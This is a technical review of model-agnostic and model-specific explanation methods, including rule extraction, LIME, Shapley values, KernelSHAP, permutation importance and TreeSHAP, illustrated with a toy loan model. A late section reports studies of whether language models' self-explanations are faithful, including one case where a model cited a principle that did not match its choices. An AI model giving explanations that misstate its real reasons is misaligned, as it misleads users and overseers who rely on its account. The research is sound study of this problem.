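# Model-agnostic and model-specific explanation methods: faithfulness, cost and applicability

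## What an explanation method does and what it may look at

A machine-learning model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of features describing a case, and returns an output f(x), such as a class, a probability or the next word of a text. In a large neural network, f depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and reading them one by one does not show a person why a particular x led to a particular f(x). Explanation methods aim to give people an account of f that they can follow.

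People want such accounts partly because high test accuracy doesn't show whether a model has good reasons for its predictions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

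A bank's loan model with three features, each 1 or 0, is a much smaller example. Feature a is 1 for an applicant with high income, b is 1 for low debt, and c is 1 for an address in a certain postcode. The model approves the loan (output 1) if a and b are both 1 and otherwise rejects it (output 0), so f(a, b, c) = a × b. It receives the postcode but never uses it. Of the eight possible applicants, the model approves two, (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The applicant of interest here is (1,1,1).

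### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one output. For (1,1,1), it would be that income and debt both mattered, since changing either one turns the approval into a rejection. A global explanation concerns the behaviour of f over all inputs, which here is the rule "approve when income is high and debt is low". A local explanation does not always reveal the global one. The model rejects the applicant (0,0,1), and it still rejects her if only her income rises or only her debt falls. Someone who tried one change at a time on this applicant would conclude that neither income nor debt matters, although the model depends only on those two features. Ribeiro and colleagues noted more generally that features that matter greatly to a model overall may not matter near a given input, and vice versa.

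If the bank publishes the rule, nobody needs a special method to explain f. People can read short decision trees, short lists of rules and linear models with few weights directly, but a linear model in which a thousand features contribute to each prediction is no easier to understand than a neural network. When people cannot read a model, a separate procedure has to produce the explanation afterwards. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, calls such explanations "post-hoc" and uses "built-in" for explanations that a model produces together with its prediction.

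Explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. For (1,1,1), it might attribute half of the approval to income, half to debt and none to the postcode. Shapley values are one such attribution, and they average a feature's contribution over all orders in which features can become known. A rule gives conditions under which the output holds. A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, this applicant would have been rejected if their income had been low.

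A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one, either near one input or everywhere. The obvious way to check it is to count how often the two agree. Suppose the surrogate for the loan model f is "approve if income is high". It agrees with f on six of the eight applicants and is wrong on the two with high income and high debt. A surrogate that rejects everybody also agrees with f on six of eight. Both score 75%, even though the first includes half of the model's rule and the second includes none of it.

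### Queries and internals

A model-agnostic method applies to any model because it needs only inputs and the outputs they produce. For example, an analyst can change the applicant's income from 1 to 0, run the loan model again and see that it no longer approves the loan. A model-specific method relies on the structure of one class of models, such as trees or neural networks. Suppose the bank built the loan model f as a single artificial neuron, which adds 1 for high income, 1 for low debt and 0 for the postcode c, and approves when the sum exceeds 1.5. An analyst who inspects the neuron and finds that the weight on c is zero is using a model-specific method.

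That zero shows that the postcode doesn't affect the model's output for any applicant. An analyst with query-only access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, would have to compare each applicant with an otherwise identical one from the other postcode to establish this. That means comparing four pairs with three binary features, and more than 500 million with 30. Access to internals, meaning the ability to read a model's parameters, gradients or activations, can therefore be very useful.

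Craven (1996) explained in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that the effect of one feature in a network with several layers usually depends on the values of others, so nobody can read it off a single weight.

Many authors use "black-box" for methods that see only a model's inputs and outputs and "white-box" for methods that also use its inner structure and representations. Lyu and colleagues use this distinction, among other criteria, to sort the methods in their survey into five families. Four families contain only white-box methods, while the fifth, whose methods alter something and observe the effect on the output, also includes black-box methods.

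### Oracles and units in the 1990s

The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods is older than deep learning. According to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), researchers published the first method for extracting rules from a neural network in 1988 and many more in the next decade, before interest in neural networks declined. The aim was to replace a trained network with if-then rules that classify cases in the same way. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave the field its taxonomy. One of its criteria, translucency, was how much a method uses the network's internal structure.

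Decompositional methods extract rules from each unit in a network, then chain the rules together. Craven worked through a single unit with five yes-or-no inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a constant of −9; the unit switches on when the total is above zero. One rule is that the unit switches on whenever the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, because the total is then at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, whatever the other two inputs are. If the output is on whenever hidden unit 1 is on, and hidden unit 1 is on whenever inputs 1 and 2 are, chaining these rules shows that inputs 1 and 2 are enough to turn the output on.

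The weights also shorten the search. With n binary features there are 3ⁿ candidate rules of this kind, since each feature can appear as true, as false or not at all. The sign of a weight shows which of the two values can help switch the unit on, which leaves 2ⁿ candidates. For 20 features, this cuts the number from about 3.5 billion to about one million.

This approach assumes that each hidden unit behaves like a switch with its own meaning. Thrun, who worked on rule extraction in the same years, objected that networks often spread a concept over many units, so single units do not represent clear logical entities. Researchers who study the internals of language models now face the same difficulty.

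Pedagogical methods use the network only as an oracle that returns an answer to any input, without taking it apart. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents the best-known example, TREPAN, which turns a network into a decision tree. TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's own answers. It then grows a tree from these examples, always expanding the branch where further splitting is expected to most increase the tree's agreement with the network. Ordinary tree-growing runs short of data in the lower branches because few examples reach them. TREPAN generates more examples by drawing feature values from their frequencies in the training data, subject to the conditions that lead to the branch, and has the network label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before every split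 and stopped at 15 internal nodes.

The table gives the results on test data, with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned its trees from the data alone, for comparison.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
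| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The trees did better than C4.5 on all four tasks, though on the promoters the difference was not statistically significant. On the promoters, too, the tree contradicted the network about one time in seven, which is a lot for something offered as a description of it. The networks were also small by any later standard, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. But TREPAN made no demands on the network's architecture or training, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it would work on other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. It was a model-agnostic method in all but name. (It did need training data, to know what plausible inputs look like.)

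Andrews and his co-authors had a third category, "eclectic", for methods that use knowledge of the network's internals to assist a rule-learning algorithm. The borders between categories were never very firm. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a review, lists Thrun's validity interval analysis as pedagogical. But as Craven described it, the method calculates each layer's activation ranges from those of neighbouring layers, which requires the weights. It was also among the most general methods of its time, so a method can read a network's internals without being tied to a narrow class of networks. The 1995 taxonomy had a separate criterion, "portability", for how widely a method applies. El Mekkaoui and colleagues liken both criteria to the single modern division between model-agnostic and model-specific methods.

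The terminology in older texts can mislead present-day readers. Craven calls unit-by-unit extraction "local" and input-to-output extraction "global", so his local methods may well describe an entire network.

### The 2016 case for model-agnostic methods

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the general argument for treating models as black boxes in a position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They argued that if explanation is a separate step, developers can use whatever model predicts best. Others wanted developers to use only models simple enough to read, which they thought too restrictive. A short list of rules cannot judge the sentiment of English sentences, if only because the vocabulary is too large, and images and sound are even harder to handle with such rules.

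A separate explanation method can also adjust the form of an explanation and its amount of detail without changing the model, whereas a readable model fixes both. A doctor may want the evidence for a diagnosis, while an engineer looking for a fault may care more about the evidence against it. People also differ in how much detail they can take in. The paper cites one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

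Their third kind of flexibility concerns representation, the terms used to describe the input in an explanation. Many text models work on embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words but that a reader can't interpret. A method that only queries the model can delete whole words and report its results in words. They acknowledged limits to this in their paper on LIME, a method that fits a simple surrogate around one prediction. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches will explain why, because the tint is in all of them.

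A team can therefore replace its model without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and it can compare rival models on equal terms. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated such a comparison by giving the sentence "This is not bad" to a logistic regression on single words and to a neural network on sentence embeddings. They could show both explanations as the same kind of bar chart. For the network, "not" and "bad" each received a positive weight, although only the two together make the sentence positive. The loan model poses the same problem, since high income and low debt jointly produce the approval and an attribution has to divide that effect between them.

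Only some of these advantages apply over model-specific methods. The first, the freedom to choose an accurate model, is an advantage over readable models only, because a method that uses a network's gradients after training leaves the developer just as free to choose an accurate network. The ability to switch and compare models is an advantage over model-specific methods too. A bank, for example, cannot use a procedure that works only on trees to learn how its old tree differs from its new network.

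Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that local explanations of a complex model may contradict one another, because the model uses a feature differently depending on the rest of the input. In the loan model, income is decisive for (1,1,1) but makes no difference to (1,0,1), whose debt is too high in any case. This makes it hard to understand the whole model from local explanations. They also accepted that some settings require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal there. They saw good reason to prefer a readable model when it is as accurate as an opaque one. They conceded that users can act on what they learn more easily when the model is open, because their corrections can be built directly into it.

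### Faithfulness, cost and applicability

The 2016 paper left open whether an explanation from queries alone is as true to the model as one that uses its internals. The question is hard to answer partly because researchers mean different things by "true to the model". Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, define fidelity as agreement with the network's mapping from inputs to outputs, which queries can test. Lyu and colleagues ask that an explanation reflect the reasoning process behind the prediction, and it is far from obvious that queries can reveal that process. They decline to name any family of methods as the most faithful because methods within each family differ too much.

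Researchers also disagree about which methods need less computation. Craven thought that unit-by-unit methods usually need less than methods that relate inputs directly to outputs, but *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* says the latter, called pedagogical methods, run faster. They were probably comparing different algorithms. Many of the pedagogical methods Craven reviewed searched through very large sets of possible rules. Craven and Shavlik had already replaced this search with learning from queries in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, and reported that this was more efficient.

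Whether a kind of method can be used depends on the person using it as much as on the model. Ras and colleagues distinguish the engineers who develop a network from its owners, its end users and the "data subjects" whose information it processes. The bank's engineers can open the loan model and read its weights. An outside auditor may only be able to query it, and an applicant with a rejection letter may not be able to do even that.

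## How methods that only query a model work

Most query-only methods extend the simple test of changing one of the applicant's features and running the loan model again. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 existing methods, not all of them query-only, as variants of one procedure that removes some of an input's features and records the effect.

The designer of such a method has to choose what replaces a removed feature, such as a zero or a value from another case, because most models cannot accept a blank. The designer also has to decide whether to track a single output or the model's accuracy over a whole dataset, and how to combine many comparisons into one number per feature. Because of these choices, four common methods give income in the loan model scores of 1/2, 3/8, 1 and 1/4, although all four give the postcode a score of 0.

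### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one output f(x) at a time. It first describes x as a set of components that a reader can understand, such as words in a text or patches of an image, each of which can be on or off. It then makes many altered versions of x by switching off random sets of components, and queries the model on each. Finally, it fits a linear model that uses only a few components to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to x. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

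In symbols, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z is an altered input and z′ is its list of on and off components. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, it is infinite if g uses more than K words, which caps the explanation at K words. The algorithm picks the K components with lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

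In the loan model, the components are the three features themselves, and switching one off means setting it to 0. There are only eight possible inputs, so an analyst can query them all. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is

g(a, b, c) = −1/4 + (1/2)a + (1/2)b + 0c.

In this surrogate, high income and low debt each add 1/2 to the output and the postcode adds nothing, which correctly shows which features matter. But g is off by 1/4 on all eight inputs, including the applicant (1,1,1), where it gives 3/4 and the model gives 1. It accounts for two thirds of the variation in the model's output (R² = 2/3). More queries would not reduce the error, because the fit already uses every possible input and a sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce a rule that requires two conditions at once.

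The weighting also changes the numbers. Suppose each feature switched off divides an input's weight by nine. The coefficients of income and debt then rise from 1/2 to 0.9, the intercept falls to −0.81, and the surrogate gives the applicant 0.99. It also gives −0.81 to anyone with low income and high debt. Both sets of coefficients are valid, but those from equal weights describe the model over all eight applicants, while those from steep weights describe how a single change would affect the model's output for this applicant. A reader can't tell from the coefficients alone which of the two they describe.

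Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that people can read, so they already knew which features each one used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews and limited each to ten features per review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is good evidence that LIME finds the relevant features when there are few of them, but the test did not check coefficient sizes. They also warned that a model may be so non-linear, even close to x, that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggested measuring the fit on the altered inputs and showing it to the user. For the loan model, an R² of 2/3 would have been a useful warning.

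### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a model, one treats the features as players and the output as the payoff. One also needs a value function v(S), which gives the output to expect when only the features in a set S are known. A common choice keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S and draws the others from background data, a collection of inputs that serves as the comparison:

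v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Suppose that in the background data the three loan features are independent and each is 1 half the time. For the applicant (1,1,1), the value function is then:

| Features known | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| income | 1/2 |
| debt | 1/2 |
| postcode | 1/4 |
| income and debt | 1 |
| income and postcode | 1/2 |
| debt and postcode | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

With d features in the set D, the Shapley value of feature i is

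φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ D∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what feature i adds to the expected output when the features in S are already known. Learning that the applicant has a high income raises the expected output by 1/4 if her debt is still unknown (from 1/4 to 1/2) and by 1/2 if it is known to be low (from 1/2 to 1). Each case covers half of the orders, so income gets the average, 3/8. Debt gets 3/8 for the same reason, and the postcode gets 0. The three values sum to 3/4, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 1/4.

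Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values used in this way. They argued for preferring Shapley values because, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only these have all three of the following properties: the numbers plus a base value equal the model's output at x ("local accuracy"); absent features get zero; and a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are ("consistency"). LIME's surrogate for the loan model lacks local accuracy, since it gives the applicant 3/4. Lundberg and Lee attribute such failures to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb.

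The proof shows how to divide the payoff for a given value function, but there are several value functions to choose from. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) lists three. The "marginal" one is the version above. The "baseline" one replaces unknown features with those of a single reference input. If the reference applicant has all zeros, income and debt get 1/2 each. If the reference applicant has low income but low debt, income gets 1 and debt gets 0. The "conditional" one draws unknown features only from cases that share the known ones, so it agrees with the marginal version when features are independent and can differ when they aren't. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional version, then assumed independence to compute them.

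They also compared SHAP with people's judgement. In one story, three men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and were paid $1 for each question the best scorer got right, so they earned $5 together. Shapley values divide this into $3, $2 and $0. Participants who read the story divided the money much more like SHAP than like the other methods they tested. Because the participants understood the payment rule, their answers are some evidence that SHAP divides credit sensibly, but not that it would describe a model whose rule nobody knows.

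### KernelSHAP

The number of sets S doubles with each added feature and exceeds a billion with 30 features. Decision trees have an exact shortcut, but it requires access to the tree's structure. For a black-box model, one can draw random orders of the features and average what each feature adds, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, KernelSHAP, turns the problem into a regression much like LIME's.

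They proved that the Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear fit to v(S), if each set S of known features, called a coalition, has the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With 30 features, a coalition of one feature weighs about 40 million times as much as a coalition of 15. The empty coalition and the full one have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model's average output and its output at x.

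KernelSHAP, as described in *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020), randomly samples subsets of features, called coalitions, favoring those with larger weights. For each coalition, it keeps the values of the included features, fills in the rest from background data, queries the model and averages the outputs. It then solves a regression on the sampled coalitions, with the coefficients constrained to sum to f(x) minus the average output. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as a linear approximation of the model over randomly masked inputs.

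With three features, the six coalitions between the empty and the full one all have weight 1/3, and the regression gives 3/8, 3/8 and 0 as before. The surrogate now gives the applicant exactly 1, but it is still wrong for some coalitions. When only her income is known, it gives 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8, while v is 1/2. KernelSHAP makes the surrogate exact for the empty and full coalitions, but a sum can't match v for all the others.

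Lundberg and Lee compared the methods on two decision trees, one that used all 10 features and another that used 3 of 100. For the same number of queries, KernelSHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than sampling feature orders did. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values regardless of the number of queries.

### Occlusion and permutation importance

Occlusion removes one feature at a time, usually by setting it to zero, and records how far the output falls. For (1,1,1), removing either high income or low debt lowers the output by 1, and removing the postcode has no effect. The scores sum to 2, twice the output they are supposed to explain, because the output depends on high income and low debt together, but occlusion gives each of them full credit.

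The opposite happens when features can substitute for each other. If the bank approved anyone with high income or low debt, the applicant would still be approved if either feature were removed, so occlusion would give both features 0. Shapley values would give each 1/8, because they also count the orders in which each feature becomes known before the other.

Permutation importance, a global method Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles one feature's values among all the cases in a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. Suppose the eight possible loan applicants are equally common and the model decides every case correctly. Shuffling the incomes makes the model wrong when debt is low and the new income differs from the old one, which happens a quarter of the time on average. Income therefore scores 1/4. Debt also scores 1/4, and the postcode scores 0.

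*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) sorts these methods by what they remove, measure and summarise. The table applies this scheme to the loan model, using the equally weighted version of LIME.

| Method | A removed feature becomes | What the method measures | Income, debt, postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zero | change in one output | 1, 1, 0 |
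| LIME | zero | coefficients of a local linear fit | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| KernelSHAP | values from background data | Shapley values of one output | 3/8, 3/8, 0 |
| Permutation importance | another case's value | rise in error over a dataset | 1/4, 1/4, 0 |

### Rules and counterfactuals

None of these scores shows how far an explanation applies beyond the applicant it was made for. Anchors, another method from Ribeiro and colleagues, addresses this by producing a rule instead of scores. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions that x meets and that almost always leads to the same output as x, whatever the other features are. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which presented an early version, defines a rule's precision as the probability that f(z) = f(x) for a random input z that meets the conditions. The method estimates precision by sampling, since it cannot try every input. *MAnchors*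 (2025) formalises the task as finding the rule with the greatest coverage, which is the share of inputs a rule applies to, among those that reach a precision threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the approved applicant (1,1,1), "income is high" has a coverage of 1/2 but a precision of only 1/2. "Income is high and debt is low" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. Adding the postcode would halve the coverage without raising the precision, so with a precision threshold of, say, 0.95, the anchor is the bank's actual rule for approval. Real models are rarely this simple. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives the example of a positive restaurant review whose anchor is a set of four words. Reviews that contain all four get a positive prediction with a probability of 0.97, and 12% of reviews contain them.

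Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to x that alters the output. A search that makes one change at a time can fail when no single change alters the output, as with the rejected applicant (0,0,1), who needs both a higher income and a lower debt. Ribeiro and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared LIME with a greedy search that repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction flipped. The greedy search did much worse than LIME on decision trees, since removing one word often left the tree's prediction unchanged.

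### Querying a language model

Language models are harder to explain by querying because they output text rather than a number and can give different answers to the same prompt. Comparing one answer from before a change to the prompt with one from after it therefore cannot show whether the change had an effect.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare sets of answers instead. Their method replaces each token (a word, number or punctuation mark) in a prompt with a few near-synonyms suggested by another language model. It samples answers to the original prompt and to each altered prompt, 40 at a time in the published code, and converts every answer into an embedding. It computes the energy distance between the two sets, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within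 each set. The result is close to zero when the replacement makes no difference. To see whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the method shuffles the answers between the two sets several hundred times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones.

In a contract, the words "agreement", "California" and "AI software" affected the answers more than "product" or "governed" did. In a clinical note, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues took this as a sign of stability, though a test on a limited sample can also miss a real effect. The method measures how sensitive answers are to small changes in wording, which isn't the same as how important a word is. A diagnosis might depend entirely on the word "swelling" and stay the same when "oedema" replaces it. Rauba and colleagues had no correct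 answers to compare with and offer the method as an exploratory tool. They did find a large difference between models, with a correlation of only 0.14 between the word rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

Besides replacing every word in turn, an investigator can start from a hypothesis and edit the prompt to test it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this approach in a system called CHIVE. In one case, Google's language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator changed only the parameter names, from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake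 appeared in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was apparently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

CHIVE finds such cases in four stages. It samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another language model reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response. The investigator, also a language model, then makes roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting 30 new responses after each one and applying the same question to them. Finally, a judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation. Keeping the question fixed matters because an investigator who could redefine the mistake after each edit could find an effect almost anywhere.

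Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits more than the explanations built on them, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. An edit may change more than one thing, and a judge flagged about a tenth of the edits for this reason. The investigator can also test only causes that it has thought of. (The researchers went on to use the measured effects to test interpretability tools.)

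The simplest query is to ask the model for its reasons. This needs no access to internals, but it isn't fully model-agnostic, since the loan model cannot answer such a question. There is also no clear reason to expect the reply to be true. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of these explanations depended on the model and the dataset, and concluded that they are not trustworthy in general.

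More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies of these two sets of predictions, the score is

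(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. A rise from 70% to 79%, for example, would score 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, so that four men died instead of four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes reversed, it swerved and again killed the men.

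Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. They infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such knowledge when they trained two small models to predict the effects of prompt edits. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the question remains open.

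### Where the errors come from

Query-based explanations can be wrong because of sampling noise, a surrogate model of the wrong form, or altered inputs that do not resemble real data. Running more queries reduces only the sampling noise.

Covert and Lee measured this noise by running KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from census data. Almost all of the error was random variation between runs rather than consistent bias. They also studied a version of the method that they proved to be unbiased. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. The original version varied less, and they recommend it for practical use. They also showed how to estimate the remaining uncertainty, which lets a user stop sampling once it is small enough.

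Sampling each coalition together with its complement (the features left out of it) reduces the noise further. Fumagalli and colleagues explained why this works so well by proving that KernelSHAP with these paired coalitions gives exactly the same estimates as fitting a more flexible surrogate that includes interactions between two features.

With language models, the noise is larger and easier to overlook. If a behaviour occurs in about half of responses, the difference in its rate between two batches of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it moved the rate by 15 or less. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to tests of self-explanations that treat a single run as conclusive, because both the answer and the explanation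 may change on another run. Mayne and colleagues took one answer per question, so some of the contradictions they counted may come from chance changes in the answer rather than false explanations.

More samples can't correct a surrogate that has the wrong form, but adding terms can. Fumagalli and colleagues' method fits terms for interactions as well as single features, then divides each interaction equally among the features involved. For the loan applicant, the fitted terms are 1/4 for income, 1/4 for debt and 1/4 for their interaction, which match the value function exactly. Splitting the interaction gives income and debt 3/8 each.

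But a reader who receives only 3/8, 3/8 and 0 again can't see the interaction, because even exact Shapley values can't distinguish a model that adds the effects of two features from one that requires both. A different model could award 3/4 of a point for high income and 3/4 for low debt, then subtract 1/2. It would also give this applicant 1, have an average output of 1/4, and produce the same three Shapley values for her. Yet it would give an applicant with high income and high debt 1/4, where the bank's model gives 0.

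The third kind of error arises because altered inputs may be impossible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that shuffling the columns of a population dataset can produce retired children, or people who finished school before they were born. The model still returns an output for such cases, although its training did not determine what that output should be. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) used simple examples to show that these inputs make permutation importance misleading, and suggested that counterfactual methods may have the same problem. Marginal Shapley values can have it too, since they combine one person's known features with other people's values for the rest.

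Suppose that nobody in the applicant's postcode has a low income, so no real applicant has the input (0,1,1), and that the bank changes its model only to approve that input. All real applicants get the same decisions as before. But occlusion now gives income a score of 0 for (1,1,1), because setting her income to 0 produces (0,1,1), which the model also approves. The score is correct for the function f, but it comes entirely from a case the bank will never see.

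The proposed remedies have drawbacks. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* recommends training a new model on the shuffled data and comparing its error with the original's. This takes more computation and measures how useful a feature is for learning the task, which may differ from how the existing model uses it. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* limits how far shuffling can move a value. In its experiments, this was much better at identifying the variables that had generated the data, but those need not be the variables a given model relies on. Mayne and colleagues avoided invented inputs by comparing real cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. An outside auditor would need access to enough real cases to do the same, and many inputs may have no close neighbour.

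## How methods that use a model's internals work

Methods that use a model's internals can avoid some of the errors of query-only methods. An algorithm that reads the branches of a decision tree can compute Shapley values exactly, without sampling noise. A gradient measures the effect of a change so small that a realistic input stays realistic.

### Decision trees

Suppose the bank builds its loan model as a decision tree that splits on income first. Low income leads to a leaf with value 0 (reject), and high income leads to a second split, on debt. High debt leads to another leaf with value 0, and low debt leads to a leaf with value 1 (approve).

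*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values from a tree's splits, its leaf values and the number of training cases that passed through each branch. To find v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known, TreeSHAP starts at the top of the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the applicant's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the training counts. If half of the training applicants had high income and half of those had low debt, the expected output with nothing known is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, as before.

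Repeating this for every set S would take 2ᵈ trips down the tree for d features. TreeSHAP passes all the sets down at once. At the income split, the full weight of each set that includes income goes down the high-income branch, but only half the weight of each set without income does. The same happens with debt at the second split. The approval leaf therefore receives 1/4 from the empty set, 1/2 from {income}, 1/2 from {debt} and 1 from the set of both. TreeSHAP adds these up by set size, because the Shapley formula weights sets by their size, and keeps three totals: 1/4 for size 0, 1 for size 1 and 1 for size 2. For a path with 10 features, it needs 11 totals instead of 1,024 numbers.

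At the leaf, TreeSHAP computes each feature's contribution by undoing that feature's split. Without the income split, the share reaching the leaf would be 1/2 for the empty set and 1 for {debt}. With two features on the path, each set has a Shapley weight of 1/2, so the average is 3/4. Knowing that the applicant has a high income raises the share that follows her branch at the income split from 1/2 to 1. Income therefore contributes 3/4 × (1 − 1/2) × 1 = 3/8, where the last factor is the leaf's value. Debt also contributes 3/8, by the same calculation. The other leaves add nothing because their value is 0, and the postcode gets 0 because the tree never splits on it. For a model that sums the outputs of many trees, TreeSHAP sums the values from each tree.

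An older shortcut follows only the applicant's path through the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its split. In the loan tree, this gives income 1/4 and debt 1/2, although both affect the decision in the same way. Lundberg and colleagues showed that this shortcut can lower a feature's score when the model changes to depend more on that feature.

The calculation above assumed that income and debt are independent. When they aren't, the two main versions of TreeSHAP can disagree. Suppose that of 100 training applicants, 40 have high income and low debt, 40 have low income and high debt, 10 are high on both, and 10 are low on both. The version described so far, the default in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), weights branches by training counts. At the debt split, it counts only the 50 applicants with high income, 40 of whom have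 low debt.

The same paper describes a second version, now usually called interventional, which uses background data instead of branch counts. It compares the applicant with one background case at a time, follows both branches wherever the two would take different ones, and averages the results over all the cases. If the 100 training applicants serve as background data, neither feature gets any credit from comparisons with the 40 who share the applicant's income and debt. Income gets a credit of 1 from each comparison with the 10 who differ only in income, debt gets 1 from each with the 10 who differ only in debt, and both features get 1/2 from each with the 40 who differ in both. The average credit is 0.3 for each feature.

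| | Default version | Interventional version |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| v(income known) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| v(debt known) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of income | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value of debt | 0.15 | 0.30 |

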